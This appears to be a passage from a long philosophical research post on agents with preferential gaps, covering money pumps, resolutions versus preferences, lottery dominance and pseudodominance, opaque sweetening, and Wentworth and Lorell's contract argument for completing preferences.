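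Treating every history as its own outcome also undermines the money-pump argument. An agent's preference for A over A- shows that it lost out by swapping twice only if "A-, after two swaps" is the same outcome as A-. If it is a different outcome, the agent may rank it at the top, and then it has lost nothing by its own standards. So someone who uses money pumps to argue that advanced agents will maximise expected utility can't also treat histories as outcomes whenever an agent escapes the pump by other means. If A- is the same outcome however the agent came by it, the policy leaves the gap in the agent's preferences open, and if it isn't, the pump never threatened the agent.

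Behaviourists face a further difficulty because most pairs of histories cannot be offered as a choice. By the time an agent could choose between "B, having turned down A" and "A-, never having had the chance of A", its past would already have ruled out one of them. Any other way of presenting the pair would add a new choice to both histories. A behaviourist who defines preference as reliable choice must therefore either appeal to choices that could not occur or leave such pairs unranked and accept that preferences over histories are incomplete.

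Twenty yes-or-no offers also produce 1,048,576 histories, even if the agent can only end up with one of three items. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) make a similar complaint about economists who treat preferences as fixed and explain every apparent change as new information about more finely described alternatives. This approach avoids changes of preference by requiring the agent to have beliefs and preferences about many more things, which Dietrich and List find psychologically implausible. They add that learning normally rules out possibilities for good, so an economist would need vastly more alternatives to explain someone switching back and forth between two preferences this way.

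History can still belong in an outcome. Someone who has promised to cook dinner may care about keeping the promise as well as about what she eats, so a description of her options that left out the promise would be incomplete. Likewise, an agent could regard being "worse than something I gave up" as a drawback of A-. It would then be informative to say that the agent has a preference about histories. But another agent might use its past only to settle choices where it has no preference, and the recipe for u(h) doesn't distinguish between the two.

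### What changes when a preference changes

Theories of preference change also bear on Dweomite's question, because they have to say when an agent's preferences, and not just its choices, have changed. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, start from cases like a capitalist businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. It would be odd to explain this by saying that the crash taught him something about charities. They suggest that people respond only to some features of their options, which they call motivationally salient, and that preferences change when different features become salient. A wine drinker may choose by colour, sweetness and price, and later start to care about acidity, although she already knew that some wines were more acidic than others.

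In their model, the utility of an option is the sum of the values the agent gives to its position on each salient dimension:

u(x) = the sum of vⱼ(xⱼ) over every salient dimension j

When acidity becomes salient, a new term enters the utility of every wine. The drinker's ranking can now change for any pair of wines that differ in acidity, whether the drinker is buying in a shop, ordering in a restaurant or choosing a gift. The businessman's choices presumably change just as widely. Adopting the turned-down-option policy has a much narrower effect, because it affects the choice between B and A- only after the agent has turned down something better than A-.

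But salience can also depend on context, which gives Dweomite a possible reply. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he will find the tempting properties of wine salient and prefer to drink. Perhaps something similar happens at node 2. Having given up A, the agent notices that A- is worse than what it gave up. This property becomes salient, and the agent prefers B for the moment. Without that history, A- lacks the property and the gap between A- and B returns.

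An agent could work like this, with its policy operating through a series of temporary preferences. But the addict's case shows that the theory also allows a policy to work without them. He stays out because of what he prefers now, not because staying out changes what he would prefer inside. A more resolute man might go in, come to want the wine, and still refuse it, keeping to his plan even though his preference had changed.

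Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish derived preferences from fundamental ones. If you learn that the lottery ticket in someone's left hand is the winning one, you will prefer it to the ticket in the right hand. This new preference is derived, because your existing preference for winning and what you learned together produce and justify it. A fundamental preference is not derived from any other preference.

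A new preference for B over A- doesn't fit either description well. It would not be fundamental, since the agent would have it only because it prefers A to A- and knows it has given up A. But those two facts don't seem to justify it, because they give the agent no reason to think worse of A- or better of B, as Gustafsson's argument about sunk costs illustrates. Strohmaier and Messerli describe someone who comes to prefer studying mathematics to studying sociology because they prefer Bowie to the Bee Gees, with no belief connecting the two preferences. They call this a local breakdown of rational agency. A preference for B that arose only from having refused A would look a little like this. A policy is easier to justify, because the agent can point to how its choices turn out as a whole, without claiming that B is better than A-.

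Models that allow gaps in a person's preferences give the clearest formal test of whether adopting a policy is the same as forming a preference. Strohmaier and Messerli describe Richard Bradley's device of treating an undecided person as a group of "avatars" with different utilities. A student who can't decide between two courses might have one avatar that assigns biology a utility of 10 and sociology 5, and another that assigns biology 5 and sociology 10. She prefers a course only if all her avatars do, so she comes to prefer biology by losing the avatar that favors sociology.

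The same test applies to the agent in the pump. Suppose it has two utility functions. Both assign 2 to A and 1 to A-, but one assigns 0 to B and the other assigns 3. To form a preference for B over A-, the agent has to discard the function that assigns 0 to B. The remaining function also ranks B above A, so the agent would then give up A for B whenever it could. If it also had a third function that differed only in assigning 1.5 to B, it would still have no preference between A and B. An agent that follows the turned-down-option policy doesn't discard any of its functions. It still sometimes keeps A, and it still sometimes takes A- over B when it hasn't turned anything down.

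### Resolutions and desires

All this assumes that something other than a preference can guide a choice. Philosophers who follow David Hume on this point explain action by beliefs and desires alone, so for them a resolution would have to be a kind of desire. Michael Bratman argued that intentions are a separate state. They concern the future and, unlike desires, they are stable and make it reasonable not to reopen questions one has already settled. Someone can want both to go to the cinema this evening and to stay at home, but once she intends to go to the cinema, she buys a ticket and stops deliberating.

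Richard Holton used weakness of will to show that resolutions differ from evaluations. Two meat-eaters might both judge that they ought to become vegetarian. One resolves to do so and soon gives up, while the other never makes a resolution and keeps eating meat. Holton would call only the first weak-willed, though he finds something odd and even culpable about the second. Their judgements about meat may be the same, but the first made a resolution and abandoned it too readily.

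McClennen's resolute chooser also separates policy from preference, by sticking to a plan even if it no longer seems best. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff, 2022) discusses David Gauthier's related view that commitments can't be reduced to desires or preferences. If you sincerely agree to mow someone's lawn, Gauthier thinks it is rational to mow it when the time comes, so long as doing so remains better for you than never having agreed. An agent that has swapped A for B, intending to keep B, doesn't quite meet this condition, because it has a preferential gap between B and the A it could have kept. To cover this agent, Gauthier's condition would have to change from "better" to "no worse". That seems a natural extension, since the agent isn't giving up anything it prefers.

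A Humean could still treat a resolution as partly a desire. According to *Resolution and Resolve* (2023), philosophers often understand a resolution either as a two-tier intention, with a second intention to stand by the first, or as an intention paired with a desire. If the desire is to stand by one's intention, then adopting a resolution adds a new desire. But this desire is about the agent's own conduct. It could support a preference for histories in which the agent stands by its intention, and it wouldn't make B more attractive than A-.

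*Resolution and Resolve* also raises a problem for both accounts: temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that a second-order intention or desire may not be strong enough to resist. This is a serious problem for Mr S. and the man in the bar, but the agent with gaps hardly faces it, because nothing tempts it towards A-. Its policy may not even be a resolution in the strict sense. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* describes resolutions as intentions to do something in spite of an obstacle, such as laziness or fear of the diving board, and says it would be silly to call an intention to make pizza rather than pasta a resolution. Keeping B rather than taking A- looks much more like choosing pizza, so an ordinary intention should be enough.

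If intentions have their own standards of rationality, those standards may also answer Gustafsson's question of what would be irrational about departing from a plan when the agent has no preference against departing. Holton holds that standing firm is rational when it shows tendencies that are reasonable for the agent to have, though a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* notes that he and Bratman disagree about when it is rational to stick to a resolution. John Broome holds that rationality requires an intention to persist until something cancels it. On Broome's view, and probably on Holton's, an agent that intended to keep B and dropped that intention for no reason would be making a mistake, even though it didn't prefer B. Gustafsson could reply that this makes the rationality of a choice depend on the past, which Decision-Tree Separability rules out. Anyone who accepts these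 norms has to reject separability in its full strength.

### Can commitment create a preference?

Ruth Chang's work on hard choices suggests the opposite, because she argues that commitment can create reasons. Sometimes a person's reasons favour neither of two options, and Chang thinks the person can then commit to one and so gain a new reason to choose it. Suppose the donor finds that her reasons favour neither charity, and she commits herself to literacy as her cause. On Chang's view, she is doing more than breaking a tie, because her commitment gives her a reason to choose the literacy charity.

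If deciding to do something gave us a reason to do it, we could justify any foolish decision simply by making it. Chang rules out the worst examples by limiting the power to create reasons to cases where our other reasons don't settle the choice. The agent in the money pump could commit itself to B over A-, but not to A- over A, because it already has a reason to prefer A.

If Chang is right, some resolutions are changes of preference, even on a demanding mental definition. Hausman's total evaluations include everything a person finds relevant, so if the donor's commitment is now relevant, it belongs in her ranking, and she has come to prefer the literacy charity. Her commitment should also affect choices between other pairs of options. A reason to favour B over A- is also a reason to favour it over A, so an agent that had committed itself to B in this way would tend to choose B over A too,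 and perhaps even over A+.

An agent that has merely adopted the turned-down-option policy does not do this. It still takes A over B on some days and A- over B on others, so Chang's view gives little support to calling its policy a preference. The unconditional resolution is harder to classify, because an agent might adopt it wholeheartedly or just to save time. It counts as a preference in both cases under the reliable-choice definition, but to apply a mental definition we have to know which way the agent adopted it.

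## What does a willingness to shift probability add, and can an agent without it be exploited?

Under the probability-shifting definition, an agent that always chooses B over A- prefers B only if it also shifts probability from A- to B whenever it can. Dweomite suspected that a trader could use lotteries to exploit an agent that doesn't do this. Whether the agent loses anything to the trader depends on what counts as a loss when chance decides the outcome.

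### Better odds at no cost

An agent meets the condition for preferring B to A- when, for all probabilities p and q with p greater than q,

it reliably chooses pB + (1−p)A- over qB + (1−q)A-.

Choosing between B and A- outright is the case where p is 1 and q is 0. The definition adds every other case, such as choosing between a 70% and a 40% chance of B.

If an agent satisfies independence, a preference for B over A- determines its preferences in all these cases. The 70% lottery and the 40% lottery each give at least a 40% chance of B and at least a 30% chance of A-. They differ only in the remaining 30%, which goes to B in the 70% lottery and to A- in the 40% lottery. Independence requires the agent to ignore the common part, so an agent that prefers B to A- must prefer the 70% lottery. More generally, Nau (2006) proves in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that, given independence and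 a few other axioms, an agent's ranking of two lotteries depends only on the difference between them, even if the agent's preferences have gaps.

But an agent can shift probability towards everything it prefers and still violate independence. Someone with the preferences in Allais's puzzle may always choose to shift probability from $2,400 to $2,500, and from nothing to either amount. By the probability-shifting definition, that person prefers more money to less, but no utility function over amounts of money fits their choices.

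The definition covers only free shifts in probability. Requiring the agent to pay for better odds would be a stronger test, but an agent can refuse to pay for reasons other than lacking a preference. If B is worth two dollars more to the agent than A-, raising its chance of B from 40% to 70% is worth 60 cents, so it should refuse to pay a dollar. Paying also changes the outcomes to B less a dollar and A- less a dollar. An agent might even use the difference between B and A- only to break ties, always taking better odds of B for free but never giving up a cent for them. It would prefer B to A- on the probability-shifting definition, though it would violate continuity.

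Noise causes more trouble for the definition. In the random utility model from earlier, if B's utility exceeds that of A- by 3, the agent chooses B over A- about 95% of the time, the 70% lottery over the 40% lottery about 71% of the time, and a 41% chance of B over a 40% chance only about 51% of the time. Read literally, the definition implies that an agent with this kind of noise has no preferences, because some shifts are always too small for it to make reliably. A sensible version would require less reliability for smaller shifts, as long as the agent still chooses the better odds more than half the time.

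### Which axiom fails

Suppose an agent always takes B over A-, but when choosing between the 70% and 40% lotteries, it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. It prefers A to A- on both definitions, and when choosing between A and B, it sometimes takes A and sometimes B.

| | Reliable-choice definition | Probability-shifting definition |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers B to A-? | Yes | No |
| Prefers the 70% lottery to the 40% lottery? | No | No |
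| Axiom it violates | Independence | Completeness |
| Maximises expected utility? | No | No |

On the reliable-choice definition, the agent prefers B to A- but doesn't prefer the lottery that makes B more likely, which violates independence. It may also have a preferential gap between the two lotteries, in which case it violates completeness too.

On the probability-shifting definition, the agent doesn't prefer B to A-, so independence doesn't require it to prefer the 70% lottery. It doesn't prefer A- to B either, since it never chooses A- over B. If its preferences are transitive, it also can't be indifferent between the two. It prefers A to A-, so indifference would require it to prefer A to B, but it sometimes chooses B over A. It therefore has a gap between B and A-.

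No utility function fits this agent's choices on either definition of preference, so the choice of definition doesn't affect whether the agent maximises expected utility, although Thornley thought it might. The definition does affect which argument a critic needs. On the reliable-choice definition, a money pump against preferential gaps no longer applies to B and A-, so the critic has to show instead that violating independence is a mistake.

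### A money pump made of lotteries

Dweomite's suggestion was to take the single-souring pump and replace the final choice between B and A- with a choice between two mixtures of them. Suppose the agent has two utility functions. Both assign 1 to A and 0.9 to A-, but one assigns 0 to B and the other assigns 2. The agent therefore has a gap between B and each version of A. Let r be the chance of A- in a lottery that otherwise gives B. The lottery's expected utility is

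0.9r on the first function, and 0.9r + 2(1−r) = 2 − 1.1r on the second.

Keeping A is worth 1 on both functions. The first always ranks A above the lottery, but the second ranks the lottery above A until r reaches 10/11, or about 91%. The agent therefore strictly prefers A only to lotteries that give A- with at least that probability.

| Option | First function | Second function | Agent's attitude |
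|---|---|---|---|
| A for sure | 1 | 1 | |
| 50% A-, 50% B | 0.45 | 1.45 | Gap between this and A |
| 80% A-, 20% B | 0.72 | 1.12 | Gap between this and A |
| 95% A-, 5% B | 0.855 | 0.955 | Prefers A |

The trader first offers to swap A for a choice between the 50% lottery and the 95% lottery. Suppose the agent's policy covers only sure outcomes, so that after turning down A it will never take A- for certain. Neither lottery gives A- for certain, so the policy doesn't apply. The agent has no preference between the lotteries, and sometimes it will take the one with a 95% chance of A-, even though it strictly prefers the A it gave up to A-. The trader could make the chance of A- as high as 99.9%. Dweomite was right that an agent with this narrow policy can be exploited.

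Thornley's turned-down-option policy is about options, and a lottery is an option. If the policy covers lotteries, an agent that has turned down A can't take the 95% lottery, so it takes the 50% one. The earlier proof that the policy never makes an agent act against a strict preference still works with lotteries in place of final outcomes, as long as the draw comes after the agent's last choice. So the agent never ends up with a lottery when it could have had one it strictly preferred.

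This wider policy still isn't a willingness to shift probability. Suppose the trader offers the 50% lottery and the 80% lottery instead. The agent disprefers neither of them to A, so the policy allows both, and the agent may well take the one with the lower chance of B. On the probability-shifting definition, then, the agent doesn't prefer B to A- even while it remembers turning down A, although it always takes a sure B over a sure A- during that time.

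The agent can also still end up with A-, because if it takes the 50% lottery, it gives up A and gets A- half the time. Someone who turns down $40 for an even chance of $100 hasn't been exploited if she loses, because she might have won something she preferred to $40. But our agent's best possible result is B, which it doesn't prefer to A, so it has risked a worse outcome with no chance of one it prefers.

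Repeating the trade doesn't turn this into a clear loss. After a thousand rounds, the agent would have about 500 of A- and 500 of B instead of a thousand of A. If the values add up, that is worth 450 instead of 1,000 on the first function, and 1,450 instead of 1,000 on the second. The trader would have handed over B about 500 times. Whether he comes out ahead depends on how much he values B, and the agent has no settled view of B's value.

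### Dominance and pseudodominance

Thornley calls a strategy dominated if it leads to a lottery that the agent strictly disprefers to the lottery from another available strategy. This definition depends on the agent's preferences between lotteries. Other tests start from the agent's preferences between final outcomes and compare lotteries state by state, where a state is one way the draw might come out.

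- Lottery X statewise-dominates Y if X gives an outcome the agent weakly prefers in every state, and one it strictly prefers in at least one state.
- Lottery X statewise-pseudodominates Y if, in every state, the agent either weakly prefers X's outcome or has a gap between the two outcomes, and it strictly prefers X's outcome in at least one state.

Thornley thinks advanced agents will plausibly prefer any lottery that statewise-dominates another. This seems hard to deny, and it matters for the agent that always takes B over A- but doesn't care about the odds. Imagine two raffle tickets that depend on the same draw of a number from 1 to 100. One ticket pays B on 1 to 70, the other pays B on 1 to 40, and each pays A- otherwise. The agent will sometimes swap the first ticket for the second. If the number drawn is from 41 to 70, it then gets A- instead of B, and on every other number the swap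 makes no difference.

On the reliable-choice definition, the agent prefers B to A-, so it has given up a lottery for one that is never better and sometimes worse. It hasn't followed a dominated strategy in Thornley's sense, because it has no preference between the tickets, but that only shows that his test can miss obvious mistakes by agents that violate independence. On the probability-shifting definition, the agent has a gap between B and A-, so it loses nothing by its own standards when it swaps the tickets. The trader and the tickets are the same in both cases. Whether he has exploited the agent depends on whether getting A- in place of B is a loss for it, and the two definitions disagree about that.

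Pseudodominance is much more controversial. In the lottery pump, A pseudodominates the 50% lottery because A is better in the states where the lottery gives A-, and there is a gap between A and B in the states where the lottery gives B. If agents had to prefer whatever pseudodominates, giving up A for the 50% lottery would be a mistake, and Thornley's wider policy would not prevent it.

A commenter on LessWrong argued for roughly this view. He considered a version of the sweetening pump in which the second offer, to trade B for A+, has only a 50% chance of being made. He said that an agent that keeps A does worse than one that trades A for B and then takes A+ if it can, because half the time the first agent misses A+ and the other half the results are incomparable. He added that someone left with A would regret not having reached A+.

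Thornley replied with a choice between careers. Suppose you score accounting 10 for money and 0 for love, and music 0 for money and 10 for love. A slightly better-paid accounting job scores 11 for money. You aren't sure how to trade money against love, and would accept a weight of 0.6 on either one and 0.4 on the other. Now consider a gamble with an even chance of the better-paid accounting job or the music career. If money counts for more, the gamble scores 5.3 and ordinary accounting scores 6. If love counts for more, the gamble scores 5.2 and ordinary accounting scores 4. You can reasonably lack a preference between the two, even though you never prefer ordinary accounting to what the gamble gives you, and sometimes prefer what the gamble gives. This is because ordinary accounting would have paid more if the gamble makes you a musician.

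The commenter objected that Thornley was giving the agent new preferences about lotteries, when its decisions ought to come from its preferences about final outcomes. But those preferences don't settle how to weigh a chance of a better salary against a chance of a different career. Thornley's agent ranks lotteries only by their outcomes and probabilities, though it doesn't rank all of them.

His other argument is more decisive, because it shows that pseudodominance leads to cycles. Suppose again that the agent has a gap between every version of A and every version of B.

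| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B for sure | B | B |
| A mixture of B- and A+ | B- | A+ |
| A for sure | A | A |
| A mixture of A- and B+ | A- | B+ |

Each option pseudodominates the one below it, and the last pseudodominates the first. For example, B pseudodominates the first mixture because B is better than B- in state 1 and there is a gap between B and A+ in state 2. An agent that had to follow pseudodominance would therefore prefer B to the first mixture, that mixture to A, A to the second mixture, and the second mixture to B. The commenter suspected that Thornley had changed the states between comparisons, but the states are the same throughout the table and the preferences still form a cycle.

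Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, use a starker example to reject the same principle, which they call Strict Statewise Maximality. Three equally likely states determine the outcome of each of three gambles.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 pseudodominates G2, G2 pseudodominates G3, and G3 pseudodominates G1, yet all three give a one-third chance each of A+, A and B. An agent that followed the principle might pay a cent for each swap and end up with its original gamble, three cents poorer. The principle is meant to protect agents with gaps from losses, but it would make them as easy to exploit as Mr S. The example also weakens the appeal to regret, because whichever gamble the agent picks, in some state it gets A when another gamble would have given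 it A+.

Pseudodominance is the same as ordinary dominance when there are no gaps, so someone who still finds pseudodominance compelling could conclude that gaps are irrational. But that argument works only if pseudodominance is more plausible than gaps, and the careers example suggests that it is less plausible. An agent that gives up A for the 50% lottery and ends up with A- has been unlucky, but I see no good reason to call it exploited.

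### Two opaque boxes

An agent who compares outcomes state by state can also seem justified in having no preference. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes such a case, which philosophers call opaque sweetening. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the Fabergé egg and which gets the wedding album, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. You may take one box.

| | Egg on the left | Egg on the right |
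|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | Egg | Album |
| Take the right box | Album and a dollar | Egg and a dollar |

However the coin landed, you have no preference between the contents of the two boxes, because adding a dollar to either the egg or the album doesn't make you prefer it to the other. But the left box gives you an even chance of the egg or the album, and the right box gives you the same chances with a dollar added. Taking the right box instead of the left shifts probability from the egg to the egg with a dollar, and from the album to the album with a dollar.

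Hare leans towards a theory he calls prospectism, on which an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one way of filling the gaps in your preferences. However you fill them, you prefer each item with a dollar to the same item without it, so prospectism requires you to take the right-hand box.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield disagree in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. They defend a principle called Competitiveness, which permits any option whose outcome in every state is no worse than the alternatives. The left box passes this test. They also find a stronger principle attractive, which says that if some options pass and others fail, you must choose one that passes. With only two options, this stronger principle is close to pseudodominance and would forbid swapping A for the 50% lottery. It would also require the agent to choose in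 a circle when the three gambles are offered in pairs. Their case against Hare needs only Competitiveness, which permits keeping A and doesn't forbid the swap.

Competitiveness is appealing partly because you know you wouldn't prefer the right box if you could see inside both, and it seems reasonable to defer to your better-informed self. Francis and Gustafsson answer that such deference is not always reasonable. If you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, you know that your informed self would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but it may still be irrational to bet.

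Bales and colleagues also object that prospectism is too sensitive to exact probabilities. If a die decides the contents so that the right box has a 1/6 chance of holding the egg and a 5/6 chance of holding the album, prospectism permits either box. But if there were only one box, also filled by die roll, you would have to take it with the dollar rather than without, whatever the odds. They find this mismatch surprising, though it looks less so once we consider how each choice shifts probability. The dollar is the only difference between your options when there is one box, but when there are two, choosing the right box also cuts your chance of the egg from 5/6 to 1/6, and you have no preference about that shift.

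Their best example is against Hare's claim that the dollar is the only consideration favouring either box. A charity tosses a fair coin to decide which box gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and adds a dollar to the right-hand box. If the coin lands heads, the casual clothes voucher goes in the left box, and the charity also puts a suit in both boxes. You would love to have a suit along with casual clothes, and only the left box can give you that combination. The right box gives you the same chance of each item as the left, plus a dollar, yet you should take the left. This shows that we can't always weigh the parts of an outcome separately. It does not affect the argument from probabilities, because the two boxes offer different chances of the complete outcomes.

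Francis and Gustafsson defend taking the right box by appealing to stochastic dominance, which compares options by their chances of yielding outcomes at least as good as any given one, regardless of which state produces them. When the options are mixtures of B and A-, this principle requires the same choice as the probability-shifting definition does for an agent that prefers B. The principle applies even if the two raffle tickets depend on separate draws, so that the worse ticket might win when the better one loses.

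Their argument imagines swapping the egg and the album between the boxes before adding the dollar. If you don't care about the swap, you should take the right box, because the dollar then improves your outcome in every state. To show that you shouldn't care, they use a third outcome that is clearly worse than the others. Suppose three equally likely states give you an apple, an orange and poison, in that order. You can exchange the apple and the orange in three steps, each of which swaps a fruit with the poison:

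1. Swap the apple and the poison, which gives poison, orange, apple.
2. Swap the poison and the orange, which gives orange, poison, apple.
3. Swap the poison and the apple, which gives orange, apple, poison.

No step requires you to compare an apple with an orange, and each step leaves your chances of each outcome unchanged. If you are indifferent to every step, then by transitivity you are indifferent to the whole exchange. The poison is in the same state at the start and the end, so you can ignore it. A defender of Competitiveness has to say that it matters which of two equally likely states brings the poison and which brings the apple, which is hard to believe.

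Prospectism has its own problem with repeated choices. Kaivanto (2017), in *Ensemble prospectism*, discusses Martin Peterson's objection that the theory permits both swaps in the souring pump. A policy about turned-down options would block the second swap. Kaivanto instead takes a vote across the possible complete rankings. Three strict rankings of A+, A and B put A+ above A, and two of those three put A+ above B, so A+ wins. But the result depends on which options are included. Without A+, A beats B by two to one if the third option is a slightly worse version of A, and B beats A by the same margin if it is a slightly worse version of B.

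### When no prize is better

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) agrees with Hare about the boxes but thinks independence leads to a stranger result. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each additional marble as much as the last, and the same goes for matchsticks. A coin toss will either give her four matchsticks and take two marbles, or give her four marbles and take two matchsticks. She doesn't prefer either outcome to what she has now, but on average the toss gives her one extra marble and one extra matchstick.

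If a set of utility functions represents Mira's preferences, she must prefer the toss. Suppose one function values a matchstick at 3 and a marble at 1, and another reverses these weights. On the first function, the two results are worth 10 and −2, with an average of 4. On the second, the two values swap and the average is still 4. The toss is therefore better than nothing on both functions, even though each result is worse than nothing on one of them.

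Lederman finds this preference bizarre, because Mira doesn't enjoy coin tosses for their own sake and couldn't rank either result against what she has. He therefore defends Negative Dominance, which requires that anyone who prefers one lottery to another also prefers some prize in the first to some prize in the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that this principle holds for complete preferences but conflicts with independence when preferences have enough gaps.

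The conflict doesn't depend on assuming a set of utility functions. Suppose one face of a four-sided die wins Mira four matchsticks, another loses her four matchsticks, a third wins her four marbles, and the last loses her four marbles. She is neutral about risk, so rolling the die is worth nothing to her. Adding four marbles to the face that loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the face that loses marbles, makes the die worth rolling. Two faces now win her four marbles, and one of them also loses her four matchsticks. To her, an even chance of these two outcomes is worth the same as gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks. Likewise, the other two faces average out to gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. Independence lets her replace each pair of faces with its average, and the result is the original coin toss.

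Lederman explores a theory that gives up independence in such cases. Under this theory, a gamble's value is its average only when the person can rank all its prizes against one another. He also thinks it extremely plausible that people should obey stochastic dominance. An agent can therefore reject independence, have gaps in its preferences, and still shift probability towards B whenever it prefers B to A-. It would count as having that preference under the probability-shifting definition, despite being far from maximising expected utility.

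He also argues against Competitiveness. In one coin toss, Mira loses or wins four matchsticks. In another, she loses two marbles or wins four. On average, the first is worth nothing to her and the second is worth one marble, so she should prefer the second. But if the same coin decides both, she doesn't prefer the second toss's result on either heads or tails, and Competitiveness permits her to take the first.

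Francis and Gustafsson also reject Negative Dominance. In their example, one job offer pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. Another is a gamble, equally likely to give $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might prefer the first offer to the gamble, which averages only $150,000 and 30 days, without preferring it to either package the gamble could give. That preference seems reasonable, and it makes Mira's preference for the coin toss easier to accept.

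Negative Dominance can also be used to argue against gaps. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) combines it with the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Suppose lives a and b are incomparable. One lottery gives two people the same life, either a or b. Another gives them different lives, with the same chances for each person, except that the first person's a is slightly improved. The second lottery is better for the first person and equally good for the other, yet none of its outcomes seems better than any outcome of the first lottery. One way to avoid this conflict is to deny that a and b are incomparable. The argument concerns which lives and outcomes are better, so it doesn't directly show that an agent's preferences must be complete, and anyone persuaded by the job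 offers can reject Negative Dominance instead.

Accepting independence limits how an agent can choose at random, however. Suppose an applicant can choose any of the three job packages directly, and values a day of holiday at somewhere between $1,000 and $4,000. She has a gap between every pair of packages, so a rule applied to one package at a time permits all three. If she tosses a coin between the $100,000 package and the $200,000 one, she has in effect chosen the gamble, which she disprefers to the $160,000 package. Her policy therefore has to cover her own coin tosses as well as the lotteries that other people offer her. It can still let her choose at random between any two of the packages when only those two are available, and an observer would see her gaps in those choices.

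## Would agents with preferential gaps complete their preferences anyway?

The job applicant who tosses a coin between two packages ends up with a gamble she likes less than an offer she could have taken. An agent that kept having losses like this might settle its preferences in advance. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with gaps will tend to do so, because a more complete ranking gets them better results even by their original preferences. If that is right, capable agents would fill their gaps on their own.

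Wentworth had once argued the opposite. He asked what utility function the world's financial markets maximise and concluded that a market may not have one even if nobody can exploit it. The AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that he had overlooked traders' ability to sign contracts with each other.

### A contract about pizza

Wentworth and Lorell imagine that they are sharing a pizza and assign these utilities to the toppings.

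| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David have a pizza that strangers offer to swap for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of those. John vetoes any swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any swap of anchovy for pepperoni. Their vetoes block a route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni, which would leave both better off.

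Suppose they start with mushroom on 20 evenings out of 100 and with anchovy on the other 80. They get one offer each evening, either anchovy if they have mushroom or pepperoni if they have anchovy. The table shows the average results of three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total utility | David's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 80 | 0 | 120 | 260 |
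| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 20 | 80 | 260 | 220 |
| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/4 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 140 | 280 |

David would refuse a contract under which he was certain to give up his veto, because he would lose too much anchovy. Under the randomised contract, an average of 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the average amount of anchovy stays the same. The overall effect is to replace mushroom with pepperoni, which both of them prefer.

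They make the random draw once, when they sign. There is a one-in-four chance that David gives up his veto for good, in which case the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Otherwise he keeps his veto, and they still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, though they now prefer both to mushroom. A utility function can represent that ranking by giving anchovy and pepperoni the same number.

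Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. Every preferential gap has this form. If preferences are not strongly incomplete, any remaining lack of preference works like a tie. One can then sort the options into groups numbered from worst to best, so that the agent has no preferences within a group and prefers everything in a higher group to everything in a lower one.

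They conclude that only preferences without strong incompleteness are stable. Anyone with strongly incomplete preferences could gain from a further contract, and would sign one unless the bargaining broke down. But the numbers they construct rank only pizzas, not lotteries over pizzas. As one commenter pointed out, an expected utility maximiser must also satisfy independence, and Wentworth replied that he had not looked into that axiom much. So the argument, if it works, shows that an agent would come to have a complete ranking of outcomes, but it doesn't settle the agent's attitude to risk.

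People may fail to agree on a contract because drafting it costs money, or because they keep their valuations private and miss deals that would benefit both sides. John and David might expect different offers, so there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. These are good reasons to doubt that a market or a committee will complete its preferences. They matter much less for a single agent whose gaps come from having several utility functions, because it has only one set of beliefs and can simply commit itself.

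### Foresight instead of a contract

Thornley replied that the argument depends on the pair considering only the next swap and refusing it unless both of them gain. Wentworth had suggested the same cautious policy for single agents, and an agent following it misses A+ in the single-sweetening pump. Under the Caprice Rule, a pair that knew a pepperoni offer would follow would swap mushroom for anchovy and then either keep the anchovy or take the pepperoni. They would never end up with mushroom, so a contract to turn mushroom into pepperoni would change nothing.

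A short-sighted agent ends up with mushroom, but it never finds out that it could have had pepperoni, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley concludes that signing the contract is unnecessary for an agent with foresight and wouldn't occur to a short-sighted one.

The contract makes sense if someone with foresight chooses the preferences of an agent that will lack it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their pair looks ahead when signing but not when trading. They suggest this could describe a designer who sets an agent's preferences beforehand, or evolution shaping an animal's. Thornley accepts that a designer might do this. But coherence arguments were supposed to show that capable agents would complete their own preferences, and a designer who wants an agent with gaps can leave them in.

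Even a designer needs to know which offers are likely. Thornley imagines an agent that will choose between A and B without looking ahead. In one possible environment, choosing B leads to an offer of A+, so an agent that picks A misses out. In the other, choosing A leads to an offer of B+, so an agent that picks B misses out. If the environments are equally likely and the agent picks A with probability p, its chance of missing out is

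0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is, so committing it to A or to B achieves nothing. If the chance of the first environment is 0.6, committing the agent to B reduces its chance of missing out to 0.4. To get any lower, the designer has to give it foresight, and then it can avoid missing out with its gaps intact.

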